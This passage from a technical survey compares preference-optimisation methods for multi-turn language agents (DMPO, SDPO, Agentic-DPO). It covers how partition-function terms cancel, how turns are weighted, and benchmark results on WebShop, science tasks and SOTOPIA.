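Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that DPO doesn't suit multi-turn tasks because $Z(s)$ depends on the state. This overlooks the cancellation between successive turns, but their method, DMPO, doesn't rely on it. Instead of penalising changes in the policy at each state, they penalise changes in the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, which is how often the agent reaches a state and takes a certain action there. The solution has the familiar form

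$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z$$

There is now one $Z$ for all states and actions, much as JPO has one for all prompts and responses. But a five-turn trajectory contains five copies of $\beta\log Z$ and a three-turn trajectory only three, so they don't cancel. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's total by the sum of its turns' weights, which leaves one copy on each side. In the final loss, the implicit reward of turn $t$ in a trajectory of $T$ turns has the weight

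$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 and the first turn is $t=0$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the weights for three turns are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

A drawback of the division is that DMPO compares average rewards per turn instead of totals. The optimal occupancy measure may also be impossible to reach, since an agent can't make a website show certain pages more often. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their loss a good approximation.

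The DMPO paper compares its method with ETO, which uses the plain DPO loss on whole trajectories. With Llama-2-7B, the average reward on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, was 0.701 for DMPO and 0.698 for ETO. On science tasks, DMPO averaged 0.724 and ETO 0.685, but these fell to 0.617 and 0.611 on kinds of task not seen in training. DMPO's clearest advantage came when the losing trajectories were long and full of repeated or meaningless actions. Giving late turns less weight would help in such cases even if the partition function played no part.

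### Equal segments and single actions

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues that DMPO counts the discount twice and doesn't prove that dividing by length is valid. Its method finds the turn where a conversation went wrong, samples five new continuations from that point and keeps the best. It then compares segments with the same number of turns from the old and new versions, so the copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel without dividing by length.

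The derivation has a gap, although the paper calls it rigorous. Substituting the paper's formula for the occupancy measure would give earlier turns more weight than later ones, but the loss it uses weights all turns equally and is just the plain trajectory loss applied to a segment. The conversation partner is also another language model whose replies vary, so chance still has some effect on how the conversations go.

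Ma and colleagues tested SDPO, ETO and DMPO on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social tasks such as negotiation. When Llama-3.1-8B talked to a copy of itself, its average score for reaching its goal was 8.56 out of 10 with SDPO, 8.29 with ETO and 8.28 with DMPO. ETO and DMPO used the same training data, so DMPO's correction made no visible difference. SDPO's lead probably comes from better-chosen turns.

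Another option is to compare single actions. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes states from an expert's trajectory and samples the model's next action in each one, without continuing the task. The expert's action and the model's then have exactly the same history, so the prompt term cancels however random the environment is. But training on one turn may not improve later turns. In Ma and colleagues' test, DPO on the single faulty turn raised the score only from 7.81 before preference training to 7.95, and it hardly changed the relative probabilities of the better and worse responses in later turns.
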